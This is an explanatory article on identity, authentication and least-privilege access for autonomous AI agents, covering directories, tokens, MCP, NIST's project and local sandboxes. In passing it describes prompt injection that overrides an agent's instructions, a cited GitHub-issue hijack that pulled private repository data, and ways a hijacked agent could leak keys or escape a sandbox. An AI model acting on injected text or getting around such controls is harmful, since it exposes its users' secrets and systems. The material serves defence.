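# Authentication and permissions for autonomous AI agents: central directories, per-machine credentials, and agents that are short-lived, copied or changed

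## What do identity and permission mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and work on a task with little supervision. When an agent tries to read a file, query a database or change a program, the system that controls access runs two checks. Authentication establishes that the requester is who or what it claims to be. Authorization decides whether the requester may do what it has asked. Organisations have long run both checks on their staff and on ordinary programs, and most of the mechanisms that agents use today were developed for that purpose.

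*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), distinguishes agents from other software by their ability to act on decisions the model makes as it runs. An ordinary program follows rules its developers wrote beforehand, and its buttons have fixed meanings. An agent gets a goal, perhaps in a loosely worded message or a forwarded email thread, and works out the steps itself, and this difference causes most of the problems with agents' access.

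### One coding agent, 200 laptops

In an invented but ordinary example, a company has 200 developers, each with a coding agent on their laptop. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list software development among the uses they might study. One developer, Dana, tells her agent to fix a rounding error in the billing code. The agent reads the billing repository, which holds the code and its history, and queries a test database to reproduce the error. It then writes a fix on a separate branch of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main version.

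Dana and her agent are both principals. A principal is any person, organisation, program or agent to which a system can grant access. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principal is therefore "the unit of accountability". This matters especially for agents, because if the company's systems treat Dana and her agent as one principal, nobody can later separate what she did from what it did.

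A principal authenticates by presenting a credential, and the agent on Dana's laptop could hold either of two common kinds. A static key is a long-lived secret. Dana generates a random string in the database's settings and pastes it into a file on her laptop, and the database accepts that string from anyone who presents it until someone replaces it. For a signed access token, an issuing service writes a short statement (the holder is the coding agent, it acts for Dana, and it may read the test database until 10:40) and signs it with a private cryptographic key. The database checks the signature against the issuer's public key, checks the time, and reads what the holder may do. Changing one character of the statement makes the signature check fail. Many such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so a thief who copies one has the agent's access until 10:40.

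Neither credential alone determines whether the agent *should* read a particular table. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish having a tool from being authorized to use it. The agent may have a working database program on the laptop but no permission to use it on customer data. They also treat each boundary as a separate decision, so permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. An instruction in the prompt can't replace these controls. Dana can write "never touch production", and the model will probably comply, but text it reads during the task can cause it to ignore the instruction. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock therefore puts enforcement in the network and in the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and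 can refuse them.

The usual rule for how much access an agent should have is least privilege, which means giving a principal only the access its task needs. Dana's request needs permission to read one repository, write to one branch, read the test database and open a pull request.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, supplied the standard way to write such rules down. His table has a row for each "domain" (roughly, a context in which a program runs and has certain powers) and a column for each thing that needs protecting. The cell where they meet lists the kinds of access allowed. With principals as the rows, one corner of the company's table might look like this:

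| | Billing repository | Test database | Production database | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, write | read, write | read | open, approve |
| Coding agent on Dana's laptop | read, write to its own branch | read | none | open |
| Nightly build job | read | read, write | none | none |

Real systems store parts of the table rather than the whole. With 200 developers, 200 agents and a few hundred repositories, nearly every cell would be empty, and Lampson already thought it impractical to store such a sparse matrix directly. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the two ways to divide the table.

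A resource can keep its own column as an access control list. The pull-request system would then hold a list that reads "Dana: open, approve; coding agent on Dana's laptop: open", and look up whoever makes a request. Alternatively, a principal can carry its row as a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets. The coding agent would hold one for the billing repository, one for the test database and one for opening pull requests, and each service would accept a valid ticket without looking up the holder's name.

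Both cuts contain the same information, from which, Miller and colleagues complain, generations of students and researchers concluded that the two are equivalent. They object that the table shows a single moment, while rights and principals change. A column has to name principals, so whoever edits it must know which ones exist at the time. That is manageable for 200 employees but difficult when principals come and go all day, so list-based systems in practice name broad accounts and let every program running under an account share its rights. If Dana starts three copies of her agent at once, the list above has one entry for all three. Capability systems attach rights to a single running instance and easily handle instances that start further instances.

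Tickets also have drawbacks. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of the 1975 tutorial, describes a case in which a user called Doe gives Smith a ticket for some data and then regrets it. Doe cannot disable Smith's copy without destroying the data. Smith can pass on further copies without Doe's knowledge, and Doe would have to search the entire system to find out who has access. Miller and colleagues answer that the owner can hand out a ticket to an intermediary, which forwards requests to the real resource until the owner tells it to stop. This works, but only if the owner set up the intermediary in advance. In Dana's company, deleting the agent's entry from a resource's list stops its next request to that resource, but a ticket the agent already holds keeps working unless someone planned a way to revoke it (withdraw it early).

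### Why existing accounts fit badly

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use Dana's account. The agent then gets every permission in her row, including access to the production database and the power to approve other people's pull requests, neither of which is relevant to a rounding error. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent acts with a person's credential, every later log shows the person acting. Staff accounts also rely on the personnel department recording when someone joins, changes jobs or leaves, and there are no such records for a program that starts at 10:20 and stops at 10:40.

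The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program such as the nightly build job. Companies have many of these accounts and keys. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human one, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites surveys by the security company CyberArk that found several dozen. The ratio presumably depends a lot on what is counted. The second work also describes how developers create long-lived keys for service accounts, embed them in configuration files, attach standing permissions and never review them. This is careless but tolerable for a build job, which uses its access the same way every night. An agent, however, chooses its actions based on inputs its developer never saw, and it can hand work to other agents.

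Suppose Dana's agent discovers that the rounding rule is in a shared library, in a repository she never mentioned. A grant broad enough to cover such surprises also covers much that the task won't need, while a narrow one stops the agent from finishing. Zhou and Zhang attribute this problem to the user handing over authority while the plan is still incomplete. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take.

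Speed is a separate problem because, as Silverlock points out, an agent with a database connection and internet access can copy out a table before monitoring tuned to human behaviour has finished taking its sample. Short lifetimes also cause difficulty, because a service account's key outlasts a twenty-minute task and stays in memory, logs or settings, where someone else can take it. Agents are also easy to duplicate. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone with access can copy a software image, model file or key any number of times, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. If all 200 laptops hold the same database key, their requests all appear to come from one user.

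Practice seems to lag behind opinion here. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports a survey of 400 security leaders by Omdia, its sister research firm, in which a slight majority of identity leaders regarded agents as a category of their own. Otsuka and colleagues, quoting another source, report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals and 45.6% run them on shared keys. The figures come from different samples and questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

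People disagree about how much new technology this requires. Otsuka and colleagues want identity infrastructure for agents "designed from first principles" because, they argue, an agent has no body, no lasting memory by default and no legal standing. South treats an agent that calls a service as a client program like any other, and argues that existing standards work well while the agent, its user and the services belong to one organisation and the user is present. South's view looks closer to the truth for the company with 200 laptops, since one administration controls everything the agent touches. Otsuka and colleagues partly support this view in their review. They rate the main standards for identifying running programs as ready for production, and find the worst gaps where authority passes through several agents in a row or crosses between organisations.

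NIST, too, proposes to build on existing standards, but it has not yet published implementation guidance. Its concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of those comments and was still soliciting more. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is its new term, super intelligence, for what the concept paper called AI.)

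### Four meanings of "the agent's identity"

If a colleague asks Dana which agent opened the pull request, she could reasonably name the model, the company's configuration of it, the process on her laptop, or the authority she gave it. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish these four because people who confuse them end up with controls that do not match their problem. Applied to the example, their scheme looks like this:

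| Level | In the example | Usual credential or record | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights behind all 200 agents | Model card; hash of the weights | Stable until retraining |
| Configured agent | The model plus the company's instructions, tools and settings | Agent card; hash of the instructions | A session or task |
| Running process | The copy that Dana started at 10:20 | Short-lived certificate or token for that process | Brief, often minutes |
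| Delegated authority | Dana's permission to fix the billing error | Access token that names both Dana and the agent | As long as the grant lasts |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Someone who has the weights file can use its hash to check which weights are running. Many coding agents call a model on a provider's servers, however, so the company has to rely on the provider to say which weights are running. A model card is weaker evidence than a hash, because it is a description published by the developer and doesn't prove that the model in use is the one described. Two deployments of the same weights count as the same model, so identifying the model doesn't distinguish Dana's agent from any other agent that uses those weights.

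When most people name an agent, they mean the configured agent, which consists of standing instructions, tools and credentials. All of these can change. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can insert new instructions or steal a key without changing the underlying model.

A workload identity is an identity that a system gives a running process, based on evidence of where and how the process runs. An issuing service first checks this evidence, such as which user account started the process and whether the hash of its software matches an approved version. Signed evidence of this kind is called attestation. After the check, the service issues a credential that lets other systems tell apart thousands of instances of one configured agent. The credential establishes which process is calling but does not guarantee what the process will do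 next. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* therefore treats the credential as necessary but not sufficient for a caller that decides its own actions.

Delegated authority is an exception, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because a model, a configured agent or a process can each hold it. In delegation, one principal gives part of its authority to another, and both remain identifiable. South therefore asks that when an agent acts for a user, the agent's software and the user be authenticated separately, with a record of what authority the user meant to delegate. If the agent passes some of the work to another agent, the authority should narrow at each step, a rule known as attenuation.

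When the company wants to stop "the agent", what it needs to shut off depends on the level at which the problem occurs. A dangerous flaw in the model affects all 200 laptops, while a bad line in the shared instructions requires withdrawing one configuration. If malware gets onto Dana's laptop, the company needs to cut off the processes running there. If Dana resigns, it needs to end whatever she delegated, wherever that work is now running. Booth and colleagues ask whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or should depend on the task. This scheme can do both, because the configured agent keeps a lasting name while each process and each grant gets new credentials.

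### Two basic designs

In the central design, the company grants and withdraws access through a directory, a single record of its principals, groups and roles. An identity provider authenticates principals against that record and issues tokens that other systems accept. Dana signs in, and the agent on her laptop authenticates with its own identity. The identity provider looks up both, finds that developers' agents may read the test database, and issues a token that grants this access for twenty minutes. The database has no record of the agent, so it checks the provider's signature on the token and then answers the query. When an administrator removes the agent's entry from the directory, the provider stops issuing it tokens.

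In the per-machine design, each laptop holds the credentials its agent needs, typically in a settings file or the operating system's password store. Dana, or a set-up script, obtains one key from the service that hosts the repository and its pull requests, and another from the test database. The agent presents each key directly to the service that issued it, without involving an identity provider. The service checks the key against its own records and applies the permissions attached to it. The company has 400 keys if each laptop has its own pair, or two if all the laptops share a pair. To withdraw access, someone deletes or replaces the key at the service that accepts it.

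## How does a central directory manage agents?

In the central design, someone has to add Dana's coding agent to the company's directory before the agent can reach anything. Kalyanasundaram's position paper *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* divides an entry's life into five stages: registration, configuration, operation, governance (periodic checks that the agent still needs its access and still has an owner) and retirement. The paper comes from WSO2, which sells identity software.

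### The life of one entry

The company's platform team registers each agent by giving it a unique identifier and recording its purpose, its model version and the person or team liable for what it does. Kalyanasundaram treats the identifier and the liable owner as mandatory, since without an owner nobody is answerable for the agent's actions. Dana is the obvious owner for the agent on her own laptop, but the platform team should probably own the instructions that all 200 agents share, because she didn't write them.

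An administrator then assigns the agent to a role, which carries the permissions in its row of the access matrix. All 200 agents can share one role, so a single edit to the role changes access for all of them. But roles tend to grow, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that moving to a modern authorization system doesn't automatically fix overly broad roles.

When Dana starts the agent at 10:20, it has to authenticate to the identity provider. Kalyanasundaram would match the strength of the credential to the risk of the task. A shared secret is acceptable for a low-risk agent in a controlled environment, while a more powerful agent should sign a statement with a private key. For the signing method, Dana's laptop generates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the provider. The harness signs a short statement with the private key, and the provider checks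 the signature. The private key never crosses the network, but it does sit on the laptop, so a central directory doesn't remove every secret from every machine. (Attestation of the running process can replace the stored key.)

Dana has also signed in, so the provider can issue the twenty-minute token for the test database. Its contents are roughly these:

| Field | Value | What the database does with it |
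|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity provider | Selects the public key for checking the signature |
| Subject | Dana | Logs whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | Coding agent on Dana's laptop | Logs which program made the request |
| Audience | Test database | Refuses a token meant for another service |
| Scope | Read | Refuses any attempt to write |
| Expiry | 10:40 | Refuses the token after that time |

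The database, or a gateway in front of it, can make all these checks without contacting the provider if it has already stored the provider's public key. It then answers the query and logs the time, the table, Dana's name and the agent's name. The provider keeps its own record of issuing the token. In September 2026 NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidelines that cover token verification, lifetimes, revocation and logging, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026).

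Suppose an administrator disables the agent's entry at 10:25. The provider immediately stops issuing it new tokens, but the token from 10:20 still passes every check in the table until 10:40. To close that gap, the database could check the token with the provider at every request, or the provider could send a revocation notice. Services that keep their own copy of the agent's account need a separate instruction to delete it. Booth and colleagues suggest sending this instruction through SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems that doesn't itself handle authentication or authorization. Kalyanasundaram adds that retirement should also remove any sub-agents' identities and delegations that derive from the agent, because otherwise they remain without an owner.

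### From Kerberos to web tokens

Most of this procedure is older than language models. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Kerberos in the 1980s for a campus network with many workstations and shared services. A user proves to a central server that they know their password and receives a ticket. The user's computer can then use that ticket to request a separate one for each service. Each service shares a secret key with the central server, so it can decrypt its own ticket and identify the user without seeing the password. Tickets expire, usually after several hours.

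Microsoft made Kerberos the main login method of Active Directory, which it released with Windows 2000. Active Directory combined the ticket server with a record of the organisation's users, computers and groups, and put each user's group memberships into the ticket. A file server could compare those groups with its access control list. When an administrator removed somebody from a group, that person's new tickets omitted the membership, but existing tickets kept it until they expired. The twenty-minute gap in Dana's example is the same problem on a shorter timescale.

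Kerberos suits a network under one administration, because a web service run by another company has no reason to share a secret key with Dana's employer. OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, lets an authorization server issue a program a token for limited access, so the user doesn't have to give the program a password. OpenID Connect added a signed statement of who logged in, in 2014. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the signature. Kalyanasundaram finds that OAuth already supports both ways an agent usually works. One procedure obtains a user's consent for an agent to act on that user's behalf, and another issues a token to a program acting under its own permissions.

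### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra ID is Microsoft's cloud directory. Agent ID, which Microsoft first offered as a public preview in 2025, gives agents their own types of entry instead of treating them as staff or ordinary applications. Microsoft's documentation describes four:

| Object | What it represents | How it authenticates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | A template for one kind of agent | Holds the credentials |
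| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's record in one organisation's directory | Relies on the blueprint |
| Agent identity | A single agent made from the blueprint | Has no credential of its own; the blueprint obtains tokens for it |
| Agent user | An optional user-type account, paired with one agent identity, for services such as mailboxes that accept only users | Has no password; relies on the agent identity and its blueprint |

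An agent identity can inherit permissions that an administrator has granted to its blueprint and marked as inheritable. Policies that apply to the blueprint can cover every agent made from it. Dana's company could define one blueprint, create 200 agent identities from it and shut them all off by disabling the blueprint. Each entry can also name a sponsor, a person who is responsible for the agent's purpose and continued existence, much like Kalyanasundaram's liable owner.

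The arrangement fits agents on a company server better than agents on laptops. Anyone who holds the blueprint's credential can obtain tokens for any of its agents, so if a company copied that credential to 200 laptops, each laptop could obtain tokens for every agent. The company would do better to keep the credential in a central service and have the laptops request tokens there. That service would then need its own way to tell the laptops apart.

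### One company login, several applications

Now suppose an outside company hosts the billing repository and its pull requests. Dana already logs in to the code host through her employer's identity provider, but the host runs its own authorization server. Ordinarily, her agent would send her to a consent screen there and to another for each additional service it needs. Her employer might never learn that these connections exist.

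The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant brings those connections back under the employer's provider. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) It works in four steps:

1. Dana signs in to her agent through the company's identity provider, and the agent receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent sends this statement back to the provider and asks for a grant addressed to the code host.
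3. The provider checks whether company policy lets this agent reach the code host for Dana. If so, it returns a short-lived signed grant that names Dana, the agent and the code host.
4. The agent presents the grant to the code host's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an access token of its own.

The company's policy thus replaces Dana's click on a consent screen. The code host keeps control over its own tokens and can still refuse. The draft advises the host not to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for renewing access, as well. Without one, an agent must return to the company's provider when its access expires, and any change in the directory takes effect then.

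The grant works only if the code host already trusts the company's provider for logins, so it does little for an agent that connects to an unfamiliar service. Its specification is also still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and in August 2026 NIST still listed it among emerging standards.

### The Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for discovering and calling them. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. The protocol's first version had no authentication, according to South, and Kalyanasundaram describes what followed as quick and uneven. Many community-built servers left authentication to the environment they ran in. A March 2025 revision allowed servers to delegate authentication to an established identity provider. Kalyanasundaram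 interprets this as an admission that it wasn't sensible for every server to build its own login system.

In the November 2025 revision of MCP, a protected MCP server refuses any request without a valid token and directs the agent's harness to the right authorization server. The harness requests a token there and must name the MCP server it will use. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other service and must not forward the agent's token to a system behind it. Without these rules, a malicious tool server could take a token from Dana's agent and use it to access the test database.

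MCP's authorization rules have large gaps. Authorization is optional, and the rules apply to servers that the agent reaches over HTTP. Under the specification, a server that runs as a local program on Dana's laptop should take credentials from the local environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file. When South was writing in October 2025, MCP also had no full standard for how a server should authenticate to the platform it fronts, and developers often wrote their own solution. Booth and colleagues noted in February 2026 that MCP's authorization follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft. An optional extension lets companies use the Identity Assertion grant with MCP where both ends support them.

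### The case for one directory

If the shared instructions for the 200 coding agents turn out to contain a line that makes them copy customer data into test files, the company needs to find out where this configuration is running, stop it, and learn what it has already done. With a directory, an administrator can search for every agent that uses the configuration and disable them together. Investigators can then look for the same agent names in the logs of the database, the code host and the identity provider. No other design makes all of this so easy, which is the best reason to accept the work of running a directory.

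A central policy can also spare users some interruptions. If Dana has to approve every tool her agent connects to, she will soon approve them without reading. South recommends that companies let a central authorization server decide instead, based on broader policies. An administrator then has to make the judgement, and a careless policy affects 200 people instead of one.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from a subgroup that studies threats to AI agents, reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants into email and document systems with partners' own credentials, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are members' reports rather than a survey, and they mainly support giving each agent its own identity. A key issued on one machine in the agent's own name would also distinguish Dana from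 her agent in the logs. A directory adds the same name in every service's log, so nobody has to work out which of 400 keys belonged to whom.

### Agents the directory misses

A directory lists only the agents that somebody has registered. If Dana downloads another agent and gives it her password, the agent's logins look like Dana's. Kalyanasundaram raises the same problem with agents that run as browser extensions or plug-ins, which the identity system can't count or revoke. NIST acknowledges that agents on people's own machines make a central record hard to maintain, and expects such agents to persist because many developers prefer to work locally. A company could block unregistered programs at its network and services, but as long as an agent can use a person's logged-in session, the inventory will be incomplete and the company won't know by how much.

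Slow registration makes this worse, because the easiest way to meet a tight deadline is to reuse existing keys. Identity teams told the OpenID Foundation subgroup that they get days, not months, to enable agents' access to company systems. MCP tried automatic registration, letting any client program register itself and receive credentials, but South objects that a public, unauthenticated registration page fills the records with anonymous clients. In the November 2025 revision, the preferred method is for a client to publish its description at a web address, which then serves as its identifier. This is quicker than a form and identifies the client, but it doesn't name a person responsible for the agent. A company could get both speed and a named owner by letting staff register agents through a self-service page that copies the owner's name from their login.

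Dependence on the identity provider is harder to remove. Suppose all 200 agents started at evenly spaced times and hold twenty-minute tokens that they renew only at expiry. If the provider goes down, about 50 agents lose access within five minutes and all of them within twenty. Five-minute tokens would cut off a disabled agent sooner, but an outage would stop the whole group within five minutes. If the database checks every request with the provider, disabling an agent takes effect immediately, but so does an outage. Companies can run several copies of the provider, which helps with hardware failures but less with a bad configuration that reaches every copy. Centralization also creates a security risk, because a thief with the provider's signing key can forge tokens for any principal.

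### NIST's project

NIST is still at an early stage of turning this into tested guidance. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from February to April 2026, proposed building example systems from commercial products in NIST's laboratory and publishing the details as a practice guide. It limited the work to agents inside enterprises and excluded external agents from untrusted sources. Its candidate standards included OAuth, OpenID Connect, SCIM and MCP.

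Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said in a conference talk that the responses came to around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre takes up a subject. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses too, where a business has little control over the agents that approach it.

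*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 27 October 2026) sets out ten tenets for the coming work. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that the organisation can revoke. The rules on what an agent may do should stay separate from the agent's own decisions, and its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet.

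The notice for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still called the demonstration project "planned", and the NCCoE now takes comments on a rolling basis. NIST has not yet published a working example that an administrator could copy, or a test of how well the pieces work together.

### Extend the old standards or start again?

NIST, the OpenID Foundation and Kalyanasundaram want to adapt OAuth, OpenID Connect and related standards to agents. Otsuka and colleagues want an identity system designed from the start around agents' peculiarities. Galluzzo says that more of NIST's respondents favour adapting existing standards than replacing them. I don't expect that count to settle much, because WSO2 sells products built on these standards, the OpenID Foundation maintains one of them, and many other respondents presumably have similar interests.

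Otsuka and colleagues expect systems designed for people to fail when companies extend them to agents, because agents lack a person's body, continuity and legal standing. Their comparison leaves out programs such as nightly build jobs, which also lack a body and legal standing and which companies have authenticated for years. Their ratings of existing standards also suggest that agents can be treated like such programs. SAML, an older login standard that assumes a person at a browser, fails, while the standards built for running programs pass.

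Their better argument is that no credential can guarantee an agent's conduct, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. A staff login doesn't guarantee an employee's conduct either, though a stranger can't usually redirect an employee with a sentence hidden in a document. Whether this counts as a failure of *identity* depends on the definition. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as the continuing match between its declared nature and its observed behaviour, which login standards can't establish because they never observe behaviour. Kalyanasundaram uses a narrower definition and leaves behaviour to permissions and monitoring. Dana's company has to watch its agents under either definition, so this part of the dispute matters less in practice than it seems to.

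Legal standing is an even weaker reason to start again with a new protocol, because no protocol can make an agent liable for damages. A directory can record a person who is liable, but legislators have to decide what that person owes when the agent exceeds its instructions.

The case for a new design is strongest where work crosses company boundaries. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one handover of authority well but cannot adequately follow a chain of them. Kalyanasundaram answers that an agent can exchange its token for a narrower one at each step. That is convincing inside Dana's company, where one provider can oversee every exchange. But if her agent calls a supplier's agent, the two companies may not share a provider. For that case, Kalyanasundaram also turns to a different design, in which the agent carries credentials that the recipient checks locally.

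A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows that companies have agreed on little about how agents should identify themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* says Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent partly because it didn't identify itself. Amazon asks agents in its terms to include a piece of text in their requests, but any program can copy that text. The OpenID Foundation subgroup thinks organisations still need a way to decide which issuers to trust, and proposes signed descriptions of organisations and their keys. In a comment on NIST's August post, a reader from Hushmesh, which is working on a rival approach, objects that every agent also depends on its home organisation's operators and key management. Dana's company couldn't tell from a signed description alone how carefully the supplier guards its keys.

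People who want to extend the standards rely heavily on the standards' long record, but much of that record comes from people using browsers and from programs with fixed behaviour. Kalyanasundaram cites a May 2025 demonstration in which a malicious issue report on GitHub, a code-hosting site, hijacked an AI assistant and extracted data from private repositories. Kalyanasundaram argues that narrower tokens would have blunted the attack. This seems right, since a token for one public repository can't open a private one. But the example only supports using the existing controls; it doesn't show that they are enough. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among filings to a separate NIST inquiry that NIST's current digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

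How to manage agents across companies is still an open question, but waiting for a new design would leave agents using borrowed passwords and static keys.

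## How are agents' credentials managed on each machine?

Dana can install an agent in a few minutes, start it from a terminal and set it to work on the billing code without needing a directory entry. This is possible because the agent runs under her own account on the laptop and can use the credentials it finds there.

### What the agent inherits from Dana

The operating system attaches a user account to every running program. When Dana starts the agent, its process and every command the harness runs for it get her account. If one of those commands tries to open a file, the system checks whether Dana may read that file. It can't distinguish a command the model wrote from one Dana typed. The agent therefore uses Dana's row in the access matrix and has none of its own. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers, warns that code an agent generates can use the files, credentials and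 network available wherever the code runs.

The rounding error calls for one repository and one test database. Dana's account also holds the credentials for everything else she works on, and they lie in several places:

| Where the secret lies | What protects it | What an agent under Dana's account can do |
|---|---|---|
| Key file for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines | File permissions that shut out other users; a passphrase, if Dana set one | Copy the file, and use the key at once if it has no passphrase |
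| Settings files, including those for MCP servers | File permissions | Read the key as plain text |
| Environment variables, which a program passes on to the programs it starts | The system hides them from other ordinary users | Print them all with one command |
| Browser sessions | The browser usually encrypts its cookies with a key from the system's password store | Sometimes decrypt the cookies, or control the browser while Dana is logged in |
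| Cloud login | File permissions, and often an expiry time | Run the cloud provider's command-line program as Dana |
| System keychain (the built-in password store) | Encryption that Dana's login unlocks; macOS also checks which program is asking | On Linux and Windows, usually request any of her entries; on macOS, often trigger a prompt |

Most of these protections guard against another user of the laptop or a thief who removes the disk. Their designers assumed that any program Dana ran was acting for her. That was never quite true, and it is less true of a program that takes instructions from text it reads.

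Secrets can also leave the laptop without an attacker. Suppose the agent can't connect to the test database and prints its environment variables to find out why. The harness adds the output to the model's input, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, every key in that output goes there too. The keys probably also stay in the session's saved transcript. The agent might then write one of them into a test file, which Dana commits to the repository with the fix.

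### Separate accounts and sandboxes

The oldest remedy is to give the agent its own operating-system account. Dana, or an administrator, creates a second user with an empty home folder and gives both accounts access to the folder containing the billing repository. She then starts the harness under the new account with a clean set of environment variables. If the agent tries to open her SSH key or her browser's files, the operating system denies access. The laptop's logs can also record her commands and the agent's under separate accounts. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version of this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which on Windows runs the model's commands as a separate user called CodexSandboxOffline.

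A second account doesn't by itself restrict the agent's network access, and the agent can still read any file open to all users. Nor does it protect credentials that Dana moves into the new account so that the agent can do its job. If she copies her own database key there, the database still can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers.

A sandbox limits a process more tightly than its account's permissions do. In the manual for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the user names the files and internet domains that shell commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on each command and anything it starts. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network, because a hijacked agent could send out an SSH key if the network were open, or use unrestricted file access to break out of the sandbox and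 reach the network.

Codex starts with its network access off. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox on the user's machine typically confines it to the current workspace, the folder it is working in, and a separate policy determines when it must stop and ask the user. On Linux, however, according to Vaughan's account from May 2026, Codex mounts the entire disk as read-only and then makes the workspace writable. A command in that sandbox can't alter Dana's SSH key, but it can read the key if her account can. The network block stops the command from sending the key anywhere, but the harness still passes the command's output, which could include the key, to the model.

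Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set moments) still run directly on the user's machine. An MCP server that holds the test database password is therefore outside the sandbox. Dana can bring all of these inside by starting Claude Code itself in Anthropic's sandbox program, and she can confine a single MCP server the same way.

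On Linux, Anthropic makes the filter that blocks Unix domain sockets an optional extra. Programs on the same machine use these sockets to exchange messages. A helper program often keeps Dana's unlocked SSH key in memory and signs login requests that arrive through one of these sockets, so a command that can reach that socket may be able to log in as Dana without reading the key file.

Even a complete sandbox has to allow some outgoing traffic for the agent to open a pull request. Anthropic warns that any outgoing connection can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can still damage the project. If Dana allows connections to the code host, her agent could push a file containing a secret there. A sandbox therefore works best when it contains few secrets.

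Companies can manage these settings centrally instead of leaving them to each developer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company runs Codex on its own staff's machines. The required settings allow only two sandbox modes, one that can only read and one that can also write to the workspace. A company-wide network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The example configuration also makes a general development folder writable, which is convenient but means an agent working on one project could change the code of any other project in that folder.

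### Keeping the key away from the model

If Dana has to give the agent a database key, she can store it in the system keychain and put only the entry's name in the settings file. When the harness starts the database tool, it fetches the key and passes it to that tool. Nobody can then leak the key by committing the settings file or copying it into a backup. But the key is in the tool's memory while the tool runs, and on most systems an agent running under Dana's account could read it from the keychain. The keychain is much more useful when the agent has its own account and can't open Dana's entries.

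She can also avoid copying a secret at all. An agent can sign in to the code host with the same kind of key pair it can use with an identity provider, and the code host receives only the public key. The private key never appears in a set-up script, chat message or email, and a thief who breaks into the code host's records finds only public keys. Because each laptop has its own pair, the company can remove one without affecting the other 199. A reader from Atsign, which builds such a system, says in a comment on NIST's August post that the agent's configuration then holds a name instead of a secret.

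A program running under the same account can copy a private key stored in an ordinary file, but not one kept in the laptop's security chip. Locally generated keys work well for SSH access to code repositories, and some databases accept them, but many web services accept only static keys or bearer tokens.

A local proxy handles those services better, because the agent can use the secret without holding it. For the code host, it could work like this:

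1. Dana gives the real access token to the proxy, a small program that runs outside the agent's sandbox and under a different account.
2. The agent sends its request to the proxy, with a local credential that no other service accepts.
3. The proxy compares the request with its rules, which might allow a push to the agent's own branch and nothing else.
4. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real token and forwards it to the code host.
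5. The proxy returns the code host's answer to the agent without the token.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an arrangement like this for Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Inside the sandbox, the program that handles the repository authenticates to the proxy with a credential made for this purpose. The proxy verifies the credential and checks what the agent is doing, for example that it is pushing only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token. The same arrangement can work on a laptop.

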